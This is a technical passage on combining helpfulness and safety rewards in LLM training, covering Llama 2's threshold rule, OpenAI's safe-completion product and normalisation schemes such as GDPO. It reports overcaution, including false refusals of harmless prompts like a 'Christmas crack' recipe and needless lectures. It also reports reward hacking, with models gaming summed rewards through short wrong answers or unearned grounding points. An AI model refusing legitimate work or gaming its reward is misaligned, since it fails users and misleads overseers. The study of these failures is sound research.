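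A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses. At 0.5, the safety model's recall is 90.4%, although Touvron and colleagues don't report how many safe responses it would flag by mistake. Recall at 0.5 was 73.0% without the loss term they added to train the model to separate safe from unsafe responses. Training on absolute labels also helps give the safety score a meaningful zero, as it does for Safe RLHF's cost model, so a fixed threshold is easier to defend here than for a safety model trained only on ranked pairs.

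The threshold matters only for untagged prompts, since tagged prompts always use the safety score. But annotators wrote the prompts in Meta's safety data to provoke unsafe behaviour, so they probably resemble tagged prompts more than untagged ones. Unsafe responses are rarer on ordinary prompts, so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If 1% of responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of the flagged responses would be unsafe. The safety model probably makes fewer mistakes on plainly harmless prompts, but a developer can't assume a precision of 0.89 on ordinary prompts.

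### Why the sigmoid is undone

A sigmoid compresses the differences among scores near 0 and among scores near 1. A rise in helpfulness from 0.98 to 0.998 is as large on the raw scale as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. The logit restores these differences. Without it, an excellent response would receive only slightly more reward than a very good one during PPO training.

At the top of the range, inverting the sigmoid spreads scores apart, whereas the log-sigmoid transform compresses them. Each row of the table shows the same rise of 0.018 in the sigmoid's output.

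| Rise in the sigmoid score | Gain after taking the logarithm | Gain after taking the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.020 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
| 0.500 to 0.518 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.980 to 0.998 | 0.02 | 2.32 |

The log-sigmoid transform and the logit treat very poor responses almost identically. For very good responses, the log-sigmoid gives almost no further reward as scores rise, while the logit keeps increasing without limit. Llama 2's use of the logit therefore encourages the model to produce responses with extreme helpfulness scores, where Bai and colleagues found reward models least reliable. Whitening does not cap these gains, because it only rescales them.

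### What the paper leaves open about whitening

Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stable training and for balancing the reward with the KL penalty, but they don't define it. Whitening a list of scores usually means dividing them by their standard deviation, often after subtracting their mean. The paper doesn't specify whether Meta subtracted the mean, or whether the list was the batch of 512, a mini-batch of 64 or a longer history. It also doesn't specify whether tagged and untagged prompts shared one list.

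PPO drew one response per prompt, so the list must mix scores for responses to different prompts. If the scores' standard deviation is s, whitening has the same effect as keeping the raw scores and using a KL weight of γ · s. With γ = 0.01 and s = 2.5, that weight is 0.025. A gain of one standard deviation offsets a KL divergence of 100 whatever scale the reward model uses, which makes it easier to reuse the same γ with another reward model. However, if the standard deviation shrinks to 1 during training, the effective weight falls to 0.01, and the model can move further from the base model for the same raw gain.

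Subtracting the mean matters less, since it shifts every response's score by the same amount. Whitening the safety and helpfulness scores in one list could matter more. Suppose safety scores on tagged prompts have a standard deviation of 4 and helpfulness scores on untagged prompts have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing both by the same number leaves the safety scores with four times the spread, so the KL penalty restrains the model less on tagged prompts. Whitening the two sets separately would remove this difference.

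### What the rule rewards

The table shows the selected score on an untagged prompt, before whitening.

| Safety, σ(r_s) | Helpfulness, σ(r_h) | Score used | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.95 | Safety | −1.8 |
| 0.16 | 0.95 | Helpfulness | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | Helpfulness | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Helpfulness | −2.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | Helpfulness | −2.9 |

If a response is helpful, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 crosses the threshold and increases the reward by almost 5. Before the sigmoid, the two safety scores differ by only 0.16, which is probably less than the safety model can measure reliably. Above the threshold, the safety score no longer affects the reward, so training does not favor a score of 0.99 over one of 0.16.

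Raising a response's safety score above the threshold can also lower its reward. A response with a safety score of 0.20 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9, while any response with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.8. A perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 also gets −2.9. If a dangerous prompt is untagged, training could therefore favour a response below the safety threshold over a refusal.

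The rule compares scores from two different models, so the unidentified constant C(x) doesn't cancel. If the helpfulness model's scores for one prompt were all 3 lower, the responses that pass the threshold would lose 3 relative to those that fail.

One of Meta's published examples shows how much the tag matters. A user asks for "hilariously spicy roasts" for a comedy roast, and the paper gives the scores of five responses. The last column is the sum of the log-sigmoid scores for helpfulness and safety, with a raw score of zero as the reference for both.

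| Response | σ(r_s) | σ(r_h) | Llama 2 rule, untagged | Llama 2 rule, tagged | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults with a disclaimer | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| Milder insults with a disclaimer | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Declines, then offers gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.1 | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| Declines, with general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
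| Declines, with similar advice | 0.93 | 0.38 | −0.5 | 2.6 | −1.0 |

Without the tag, the milder insults rank first because their safety score just passes the threshold, but adding the tag puts a refusal first. Under the log-sigmoid sum, the response that declines to be offensive but still offers some jokes ranks first by a small margin.

An unsafe response can earn a high score if its prompt is missing a tag. In one example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks how the masterminds of Ponzi schemes set them up, and the response explains it step by step. They label the response unsafe and report a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. It would earn −1.3 if the prompt were tagged, but without the tag it would pass the threshold and earn 3.9.

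The helpfulness score is ignored on tagged prompts, so wrongly tagging a prompt also does harm. In another example, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. A model trained on all of Meta's safety data declined and lectured the user, scoring 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. Five models trained on less safety data played along, with helpfulness scores between 0.81 and 0.92. The lecture would rank above four of those five responses if the prompt were tagged, but last by a wide margin if it were untagged.

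The safety score also measures some quality besides safety. Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety model's training mix and was especially useful for ranking pairs in which both responses were safe. The score therefore gives the chat model some reward for writing a good refusal instead of a bare one, but much less than a separate helpfulness term would.

### Evidence from the Llama 2 paper

Touvron and colleagues tested the margin in the reward model's loss, the extra safety loss and the amount of safety data, but they did not ablate the combination rule. They did not compare it with a weighted sum, train with a different threshold, or remove the prompt tags. The threshold's precision and recall measure how well the safety model works as a classifier, not how the rule affects a trained chat model.

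The experiment on safety data can't show whether the selection rule balances helpfulness and safety well, because its training recipe does not use a combined reward. The researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and trained six models with between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose considerably and the lowest scores gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The paper describes this as a change to the RLHF stage, but the experiment used the supervised fine-tuning recipe, run for two epochs from the pretrained model.

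Another experiment comes closer to testing the rule by comparing a checkpoint trained with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage to one trained without them. Adding the prompts raised safety scores without noticeably lowering helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set. But this experiment varies the prompts, not the rule, and both experiments were scored by Meta's own reward models.

The average helpfulness scores also did not reflect a rise in false refusals, where the model refuses a legitimate request because of irrelevant safety concerns. As the amount of safety data increased, false refusals on the ordinary helpfulness test set rose from 1 case to 8 (0.006% to 0.05%). On 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model refused it as a request about a drug.

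The safety reward model can favor a response that misreads a harmless question. When asked what a dessert with a suggestive name tastes like, the chat model trained without safety data described the wrong dish and got a safety score of 0.53. The chat model trained on all the safety data lectured the user about sexual activity and got 0.92. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes goes too far.

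### Letting the prompt choose the reward

Meta's later work with user feedback kept separate reward models. Han and colleagues built the helpfulness model on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the safety model on the 8-billion-parameter one. For the safety model, they used adversarial prompts and expert annotators. Each reward model had its own prompts, so the setup resembles Llama 2's tagging of safety prompts, but without the threshold on the safety score. The work was an experiment in learning from users' reactions and doesn't establish how Meta trained the released Llama 3 models.

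*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also chooses the reward according to the prompt. It uses a moderation service to score responses to harmful prompts and a general reward model for harmless and ambiguous ones. The safety reward is 1 when m, the highest harmfulness score on any topic, is below 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise. The reward therefore jumps by only 0.1 at the threshold, and always in favour of the safer response. The paper reports that splitting the rewards gives a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using one preference reward for all prompts. This is more direct evidence for choosing by prompt than the Llama 2 paper provides.

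*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) makes a similar split, using GPT-4o to reward refusals of malicious requests and helpful answers to benign ones. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) scores both helpfulness and safety on safety prompts, but only helpfulness on general prompts. This avoids Llama 2's problem of ignoring helpfulness on tagged prompts. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), a refusal earns no helpfulness reward, while an answer earns its normalised score, with a minimum of zero. A clumsy answer therefore can't earn less helpfulness reward than a refusal.

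A rule based only on the type of prompt can still be too coarse. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared such a rule with a detailed checklist for training agents that use software tools. The rule rewarded agents for refusing harmful requests without using a tool, and for using any tool on benign ones. The checklist rated tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness separately. On Qwen3-8B, the rule cut the average risk score across four safety tests from 52.7% to 24.2%, and the checklist cut it to 15.9%. Scores for ordinary tool use were similar, at 80.8% and 79.5%. On Qwen3-14B, the risk scores were closer, at 26.4% and 24.8%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the rule failed completely, and the tool-use score fell to zero.

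Loye and colleagues also marked some criteria as non-negotiable. An agent that breaks one gets a penalty score for that part of the checklist, but the total is still a weighted average. With four equally weighted parts and a penalty of −1, an agent with perfect scores of 1 on the other three would still get 0.5.

### Letting the response earn its helpfulness reward

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained agents that search for documents and answer from what they find, and made the whole final-answer reward depend on safety. On ordinary questions, they rewarded correct answers. On harmful requests, a judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. An unsafe answer received −1.5, and a safe one received 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it was within the safety policy, for example by suggesting a legal alternative. They took the helpfulness scale from OpenAI's *From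 Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which instead multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores.

Under this rule, the least helpful safe answer scores 2.5 higher than any unsafe answer, so the reversal in Llama 2's rule can't happen. Among safe answers, better ones score higher, even when the request is harmful.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The three test sets contain harmful requests, and WildTeaming disguises them with jailbreaks. Helpfulness is the average over safe answers only.

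| Training | Harmful answers: RRB, StrongREJECT, WildTeaming | Helpfulness of safe answers: RRB, StrongREJECT, WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 32.4%, 36.3%, 87.3% | 2.55, 2.24, 2.88 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2%, 0.2%, 1.9% | 2.69, 2.65, 2.16 |
| SafeSearch, every safe answer earns 4 | 2.6%, 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.81, 1.70, 1.45 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary questions, stayed at 54.9% with SafeSearch. The last row is the most informative for choosing a rule. Without graded helpfulness, the agent was about as safe but much less helpful, so rewarding helpfulness among safe answers seems to reduce safety little, if at all. Zhan and colleagues did not compare the rule with a weighted sum. They also rewarded safe search queries, and without that reward 8.9% of the answers on RRB were harmful. The same judge model set the reward and measured the results, which probably makes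 the method look better than it is. A 3-billion-parameter version improved less, and 48.9% of its WildTeaming answers were still harmful.

A fixed penalty still allows trade-offs when the judge's verdict is uncertain. Suppose an answer would earn 4 if judged safe and −1.5 if judged unsafe, and has a probability q of being judged unsafe. Its expected reward is 4(1 − q) − 1.5q, or 4 − 5.5q. This equals the reward of a certainly safe answer worth 2 when q is about 36%, so the trained agent may accept a substantial risk to be more helpful. Lowering this break-even risk to 5% would require a penalty of −36. The developer's choice of penalty therefore determines how much risk the agent should accept.

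A fixed penalty also gives no credit for making an unsafe answer less unsafe. GRPO rewards each response relative to its group's average, so a group of equally penalised responses provides no signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this as one of two characteristic ways GRPO fails in safety training.

Strict gates make the problem more likely. In one Llama run in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), about 13% of responses passed the safety gate in the first 50 steps by one measure, and 32% passed later. If each response passed independently with a probability of 12.5%, about a third of all groups of eight would contain no passing response. Llama 2's rule avoids this because it still uses the graded safety score for responses below the threshold, so the model can learn which of two unsafe responses is less bad. However, a fixed penalty doesn't always cause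 the problem. When Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, at most 1% of its answers were harmful on each test set. Their reward for safe queries may have helped, because it can differ between two unsafe responses.

Some rules keep the threshold but avoid the jump. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' guide, suggests

R = r_h − λ · max(0, τ − r_s),

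where τ is the threshold and λ is a large penalty weight. With τ = −1.73 and λ = 10, a response with σ(r_s) = 0.14 loses only about 0.8 compared with one at the threshold, but the loss grows steadily as safety falls. A safer response never earns less than an equally helpful one. Below the threshold, though, helpfulness can still make up for poor safety at a constant rate, as with Peng and colleagues' rectified cost.

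All these rules stop rewarding safety once a response is safe enough. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) offers some support for this, although it studied steering models during generation, not training them. It grouped responses by safety score and used GPT-4 to check them. The share of safe responses rose sharply near the threshold and then levelled off at about 90%. Above that point, higher scores did not mean safer responses, so training for them would mostly have rewarded noise. But stopping at a threshold works only if the curve levels off there. Llama 2's threshold of 0.15 is probably too low, since 45% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set scored above it.

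Rules with several conditions can also reward the wrong thing by accident. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), the model first writes a plan that identifies the threat in a request and then answers. A correct plan earns 2 with a safe answer and −2 with an unsafe one. A well-formed but wrong plan earns −0.5 with a safe answer and 0 with an unsafe one, and a malformed plan earns 0 regardless of the answer. After a well-formed but wrong plan, an unsafe answer therefore earns more than a safe one on this part of the reward. Other terms in the full reward, including one for safety, may offset this. A developer can catch this problem before training by listing every combination of conditions and checking that no worse response earns more than a better one.

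## Multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, multiplies the two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the reward as

R = h · s,

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, each from 0 to 1. The reward can never exceed the lower of the two scores, so a response has to do well on both to earn much.

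Safe-completion training replaced refusal training, which taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. Refusal training works poorly on dual-use requests, where the information has both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's researchers gave o3, a model with refusal training, two requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Safe-completion training evaluates the response instead of the request, so the model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out details that would help someone cause harm.

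### What the two scores measure

Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, that has a written policy on what a response may contain. A response that fully follows the policy gets s = 1, and a severe or definite violation gets s = 0. Borderline and minor violations get scores in between, with lower scores for more severe violations.

The helpfulness score covers both direct and indirect help. Direct help means doing what the user asked, while indirect help means serving the user's wider interests, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safe alternative. A response scores high if it does well on either. A bare refusal offers neither, so it scores low on helpfulness even though it is perfectly safe.

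The table applies three rules to invented scores for four responses to a dangerous request.

| Response | h | s | Average of h and s | h · s | log(h · s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −∞ |
| Compliance without the worst details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

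The average gives full compliance almost as high a score as a bare refusal, while the product gives it zero. But the product also ranks the partly unsafe answer above the bare refusal. If the most useful safe response the model can find has h = 0.3, training will favour the partly unsafe answer.

The log-sigmoid sum has the same weakness, since a refusal that people find useless can score lower than a response that complies. OpenAI addresses this by redefining helpfulness so that a safe response to a dangerous request can still score well. This change doesn't depend on multiplication, so a developer could use the same helpfulness score in any of the other rules.

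### The product and its logarithm

If h and s were the probabilities p_h and p_s, the log-sigmoid sum would equal log(h · s). OpenAI's scores are grades, so their product isn't the probability that a response is good on both counts. But h · s and log(h · s) still rank responses in the same order, so best-of-k selects the same response with either. With both formulas, a small increase in s also offsets a decrease in h that is h/s times as large.

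The product and its logarithm put different gaps between the scores of two responses, which matters for PPO and GRPO. In the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, the product multiplies a response's base probability by exp(h · s/γ), and the logarithm multiplies it by (h · s)^(1/γ). The table shows how strongly training favours the better of two responses. Its first row compares the balanced response with the unsafe one from the earlier sections.

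| Values of h · s | Product, γ = 1 | Logarithm, γ = 1 | Product, γ = 0.1 | Logarithm, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 and 0.4455 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 38 | 395 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 1.05 | 2 | 1.6 | 1,024 |
| 0.50 and 0 | 1.6 | No limit | 148 | No limit |

With the product, the preference between two responses depends on the difference between their values, while with the logarithm it depends on the ratio. This hardly matters near the top of the range, but near the bottom the logarithm separates a bad response from a worse one far more sharply. A smaller γ can't make up for this. At γ = 0.061, the product would also favour the balanced response by a factor of 395, but it would still favour a value of 0.10 over one of 0.05 by a factor of only 2.3.

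When the reward is the product, a response with s = 0 keeps some probability. Its reward is 0, and exp(0) is 1, so training leaves its base-model weight unchanged and only raises the weights of other responses. Suppose the base model gives a severe violation 95% of the time and otherwise a safe response with h = 0.8. At γ = 1, the ideal trained model still gives the violation 90% of the time. At γ = 0.1, it does so 0.6% of the time. When the reward is the logarithm of the product, the violation's probability is zero at any γ, because its weight is 0^(1/γ).

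But an infinite penalty would ruin a training run, so a developer who takes the logarithm of graded scores has to set a floor. With a floor of 0.001 on h · s, the lowest possible reward is −6.9, and the violation in the example keeps 2.3% of the probability at γ = 1. The product needs no floor because its rewards lie between 0 and 1. This limited range may also make training steadier, since Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards are hard for PPO to predict.

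Under the product, every response with s = 0 earns zero reward. Making a severe violation more useful therefore doesn't raise the reward, which is what a developer wants, but neither does making it less severe while s stays at 0. Intermediate values of s help only if the model sometimes produces a milder violation for training to reinforce. The log-sigmoid sum does better here because a sigmoid never reaches zero and its logarithm stays steep for very unsafe responses.

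The product also fails to distinguish a safe response from a dangerous one when h = 0, because both score zero. The fixed penalty that Zhan and colleagues give unsafe answers avoids this.

Like that penalty, the product allows some risk. Suppose a fully helpful answer gets s = 0 from the safety model with probability q and s = 1 otherwise. Its expected reward is 1 − q, which exceeds the 0.6 for a refusal with useful alternatives whenever q is below 40%. Using the logarithm with a floor of 0.001 lowers this break-even risk to about 7%.

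OpenAI's paper gives no KL weight for GPT-5's training, so a developer can't use the probability ratios above to work out how strongly the product of the two scores affected that training.

### OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The first pair was controlled and used a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Both models had the same architecture, pretraining data, non-safety post-training and amount of safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two differ in many other ways, including overall capability.

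The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. About 67% concerned illicit behaviour, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers separately. It labelled each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It also rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, giving 1 to a bare refusal or an irrelevant answer, 2 to an answer with only safety education or support, 3 to one with partial help or useful alternatives, and 4 to one that fully addressed the request. The helpfulness averages include only safe answers.

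The grader also sorted the prompts by intent. Benign prompts were clearly harmless, dual-use prompts had an unclear purpose, and malicious prompts stated or strongly implied a harmful one. The grader leaned towards the malicious label and applied it to some prompts that were arguably dual-use. The table shows the change from the refusal-trained model to the safe-completion model in each pair.

| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking: safety | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking: helpfulness |
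|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | 9 points higher | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Substantial gain |

The controlled pair gives the more useful evidence. Its safety gain is concentrated in dual-use prompts, but on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model. OpenAI's researchers think the additional failures are probably minor.

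To measure severity, the researchers had a reasoning model rate the harm of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, without showing it the policy. In both pairs and for all three kinds of intent, safe-completion training moved unsafe answers from the upper two levels towards the lower two. The clearest change was a drop in high-severity answers for malicious prompts and in moderate-severity answers for benign and dual-use prompts. The pattern also appears when the researchers count severity as a share of all answers, so it isn't just because each model has a different set of failures.

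A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that sounded risky but were harmless. In the controlled pair, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI also asked people to judge answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers in random order, without the models' names or OpenAI's policy. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, with 2 and above counting as safe, and chose the more helpful answer or declared a tie.

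| | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Safe-completion training reduced the share of answers with the lowest safety rating by a third in the controlled pair, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. When the reviewers weighed helpfulness and safety together, they also preferred the safe-completion models.

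The human results matter because the automatic grading favours the new method by design. Its helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a useful redirection up to 3, which is close to what the model was rewarded for in training. A gain of more than a point on malicious prompts therefore mostly confirms that the model learned to redirect. The human reviewers, who were not given this scale, still found the safe-completion models more helpful.

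### What changed besides the reward

The controlled experiment compares two whole training methods rather than only two formulas, because safe-completion training also changes the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. In that stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant policy, records its reasoning and answer, and discards examples with unsafe answers. It then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone.

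In refusal training, the instructions allow the reasoning model to comply or refuse. In safe-completion training, they allow three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without operational details, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives. The safe-completion model has therefore seen many partial answers and redirections before it receives its first reward. These examples alone might account for much of the gain in helpfulness.

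The reward itself changed in three ways at once. It began to grade severity, credit indirect help, and multiply the scores. A weighted sum could use the same two scores, so to isolate the effect of multiplying them, OpenAI would have had to train another model with the same supervised data, h, and s, but with a weighted sum as the reward. The published comparisons include neither that model nor one that uses the logarithm of the product.

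OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether a response would make harmful action materially easier. The revised policy permits general information that the earlier one would have prohibited, but the model should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm. This revision changes which responses get a high s, and therefore changes the product of the two scores.

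### Later system cards

OpenAI used safe-completion training in all its GPT-5 models, including those that answer without extended reasoning. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the fast chat model, with its predecessor GPT-4o on difficult conversations. gpt-5-main did significantly better on requests about violent and non-violent illicit behaviour, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion training. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers found that the violations involving sexually exploitative content were of low severity. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so these results are not good evidence about the reward.

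A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still used "safe completion" as the heading for its main safety tests. The primary metric is the safe completion rate, the share of cases, including agentic tasks, in which the model's response and actions break no policy. Despite the name, a bare refusal passes, so the rate corresponds to s and not to h · s. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals of legitimate requests separately, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both safe completions and unnecessary refusals. The continued use of the term doesn't establish that OpenAI still trains its models on the product of helpfulness and safety scores.

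Average scores can also hide how a model treats related requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), an independent benchmark, uses sets of prompts that keep the task fixed and vary only the apparent intent. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently within a set, for instance after a minor rewording. Some also gave abstract answers that were still unsafe. A safety grader that treats abstract answers as safe by default would reward these unsafe answers.

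### Other multiplied rewards

No published experiment appears to have compared training a chat model on the sum of helpfulness and safety scores with training it on the product of the same scores. The closest evidence comes from work on other pairs of goals.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using agent, describes a problem with adding scores together. The reward was the sum of correctness and grounding scores, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and excess actions. Because this sum didn't require a correct answer, the agent collected the grounding points even when its answer was wrong.

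Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested a remedy on mathematics and programming problems. They combined a main reward, such as correctness, with a secondary one that is easier to earn, such as brevity. When they added the two, a small Qwen model learned to answer a remainder problem in eight tokens, and got it wrong. Their alternative gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. For rewards of 0 or 1, it amounts to

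R = correctness · (1 + w · brevity),

where w is a positive weight. With Qwen3-4B, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts was 58.1% under this rule and 22.0% under the sum. The responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Giving brevity a smaller weight in the sum delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

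Li and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of GRPO, training drifts towards the easier reward under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for achieving just one of them. The proof doesn't cover a pure product, which gives no credit for achieving only one, but a product can still fail to favour correct answers. Suppose one kind of answer is always short and never correct, while another is never short and is correct 60% of the time. A sum gives the first a score of 1 and the second an average of 0.6. The product gives both 0, so training has no signal to favour the second. The rule that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct gives the first 0 and the second an average of 0.6.

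A chat model can easily earn the safety reward by refusing every request. Adding the two scores rewards a refusal even if it is useless, whereas multiplying them rewards it only to the extent that it is useful. If a developer instead made helpfulness conditional on safety, with R = s · (1 + w · h), even a bare refusal would earn 1. This protects against unsafe answers better than h · s does but puts less pressure on the model to be useful. Li and colleagues choose which reward to put first by training briefly on each one alone and selecting the one that changes the model least, but they did not test this method on safety.

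*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar rule for answers in a search product. Scores for style and behaviour act as multipliers once scores for basic requirements, such as factual consistency, are high enough. The reason given is again that a model trained on a sum learns to improve whichever scores are easiest to raise.

Some designs soften the product so that one bad factor can't reduce the reward to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which concerns the quality of reasoning steps, uses factors of the form 1 − λ · r, where r is the share of steps with a given fault and λ is below 1. Because no factor can reach zero, the model still gets a signal from flawed reasoning. This would work badly for safety. With a safety factor of 1 − 0.9 · (1 − s), a fully helpful severe violation would score 0.1, the same as the bare refusal in the first table. Training would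 also favour more helpful violations over less helpful ones.

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, sharpen the product instead. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and trains a controller to rewrite its instructions until the response is good enough. With a quality score q, the controller's reward is

R = q⁶ · s⁴,

and it drops to zero if any critical safety measure falls below a threshold such as 0.8. Orme and colleagues argue that multiplying stops a gain in one score from making up for a shortfall in the other. Their own formula allows it, however. A response with q = 1 and s = 0.8 earns 0.41, while one with 0.9 on both earns 0.35. The larger exponent on quality makes safety the cheaper of the two to give up, so the threshold does most of the work of enforcing safety. In their tests, the controller raised the average reward across four models from 0.305 to 0.818, but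 simply showing the model its earlier attempts raised it to 0.807. Every method in the comparison used the same formula, so the result doesn't bear on whether to multiply or add.

A soft minimum also penalises a weak score without reducing the reward to zero. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, standardise each reward within a group of responses to get Z, then combine the results as

−(1/k) · log(average of exp(−k · Z)).

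In the soft minimum, a k near zero gives the ordinary average, and a large k gives the strict minimum. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 5 to 17 medical criteria per prompt, with no separate safety reward, and ran each method five times. At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum's best checkpoints scored 0.254 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.207 for the average and 0.243 for the strict minimum. By the end of training, the soft minimum had fallen to 0.217 and the average to 0.042. The results varied widely between runs, and the researchers had tuned k on the same task with the final checkpoint in mind, so the soft minimum's advantage at the end of training may be smaller elsewhere.

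The mathematics in the paper also shows that multiplication alone does not limit how far a high score can make up for a low one. The average of the Z values is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the exp(Z) values. A developer who exponentiates unbounded scores and multiplies them therefore gets a weighted sum after taking the logarithm, with the same constant exchange rate between the scores. OpenAI's product limits such trades only because h and s cannot exceed 1.

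## Normalising the rewards before the policy update

After a developer chooses how to score helpfulness and safety, the training algorithm usually rescales the rewards before updating the model. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which is how many standard deviations the reward is above or below the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

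With two rewards, the developer can combine them before or after this step. Write u_h and u_s for the helpfulness and safety rewards, raw or transformed, w_h and w_s for their weights, and sd for the standard deviation within the group. Combining first gives

A = (R − mean(R)) / sd(R), with R = w_h · u_h + w_s · u_s.

Normalising first gives

A = w_h · (u_h − mean(u_h)) / sd(u_h) + w_s · (u_s − mean(u_s)) / sd(u_s).

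If the developer combines the rewards before normalising them, normalisation subtracts the same number from every response's score in the group and divides by the same number, so the exchange rate between helpfulness and safety stays as designed. Normalising before combining gives each reward its own divisor, which varies from prompt to prompt, so the exchange rate does too.

### The case for normalising each reward first

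Liu, Dong and colleagues argue in *GDPO* (NVIDIA, January 2026) that combining rewards before normalising them discards information. Their example has two rewards, each 0 or 1, and a group of two responses. The table shows the advantages when the two rewards have equal weight.

| Total rewards of the two responses | Combining first | Normalising first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
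| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

When two responses are compared and their rewards are summed before normalising, a response that leads on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that leads on only one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Normalising each reward before summing gives the response that leads on both twice the advantage.

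This makes the signal stronger, but the sum still does not require a response to be good on both properties. A group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 1 and 2, although only the second group contains such a response. At equal weights, the method finds no signal in three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one property and (0, 0, 1) on the other, where all the totals are 1, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does. The two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for every response.

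GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results using the chosen weights, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.
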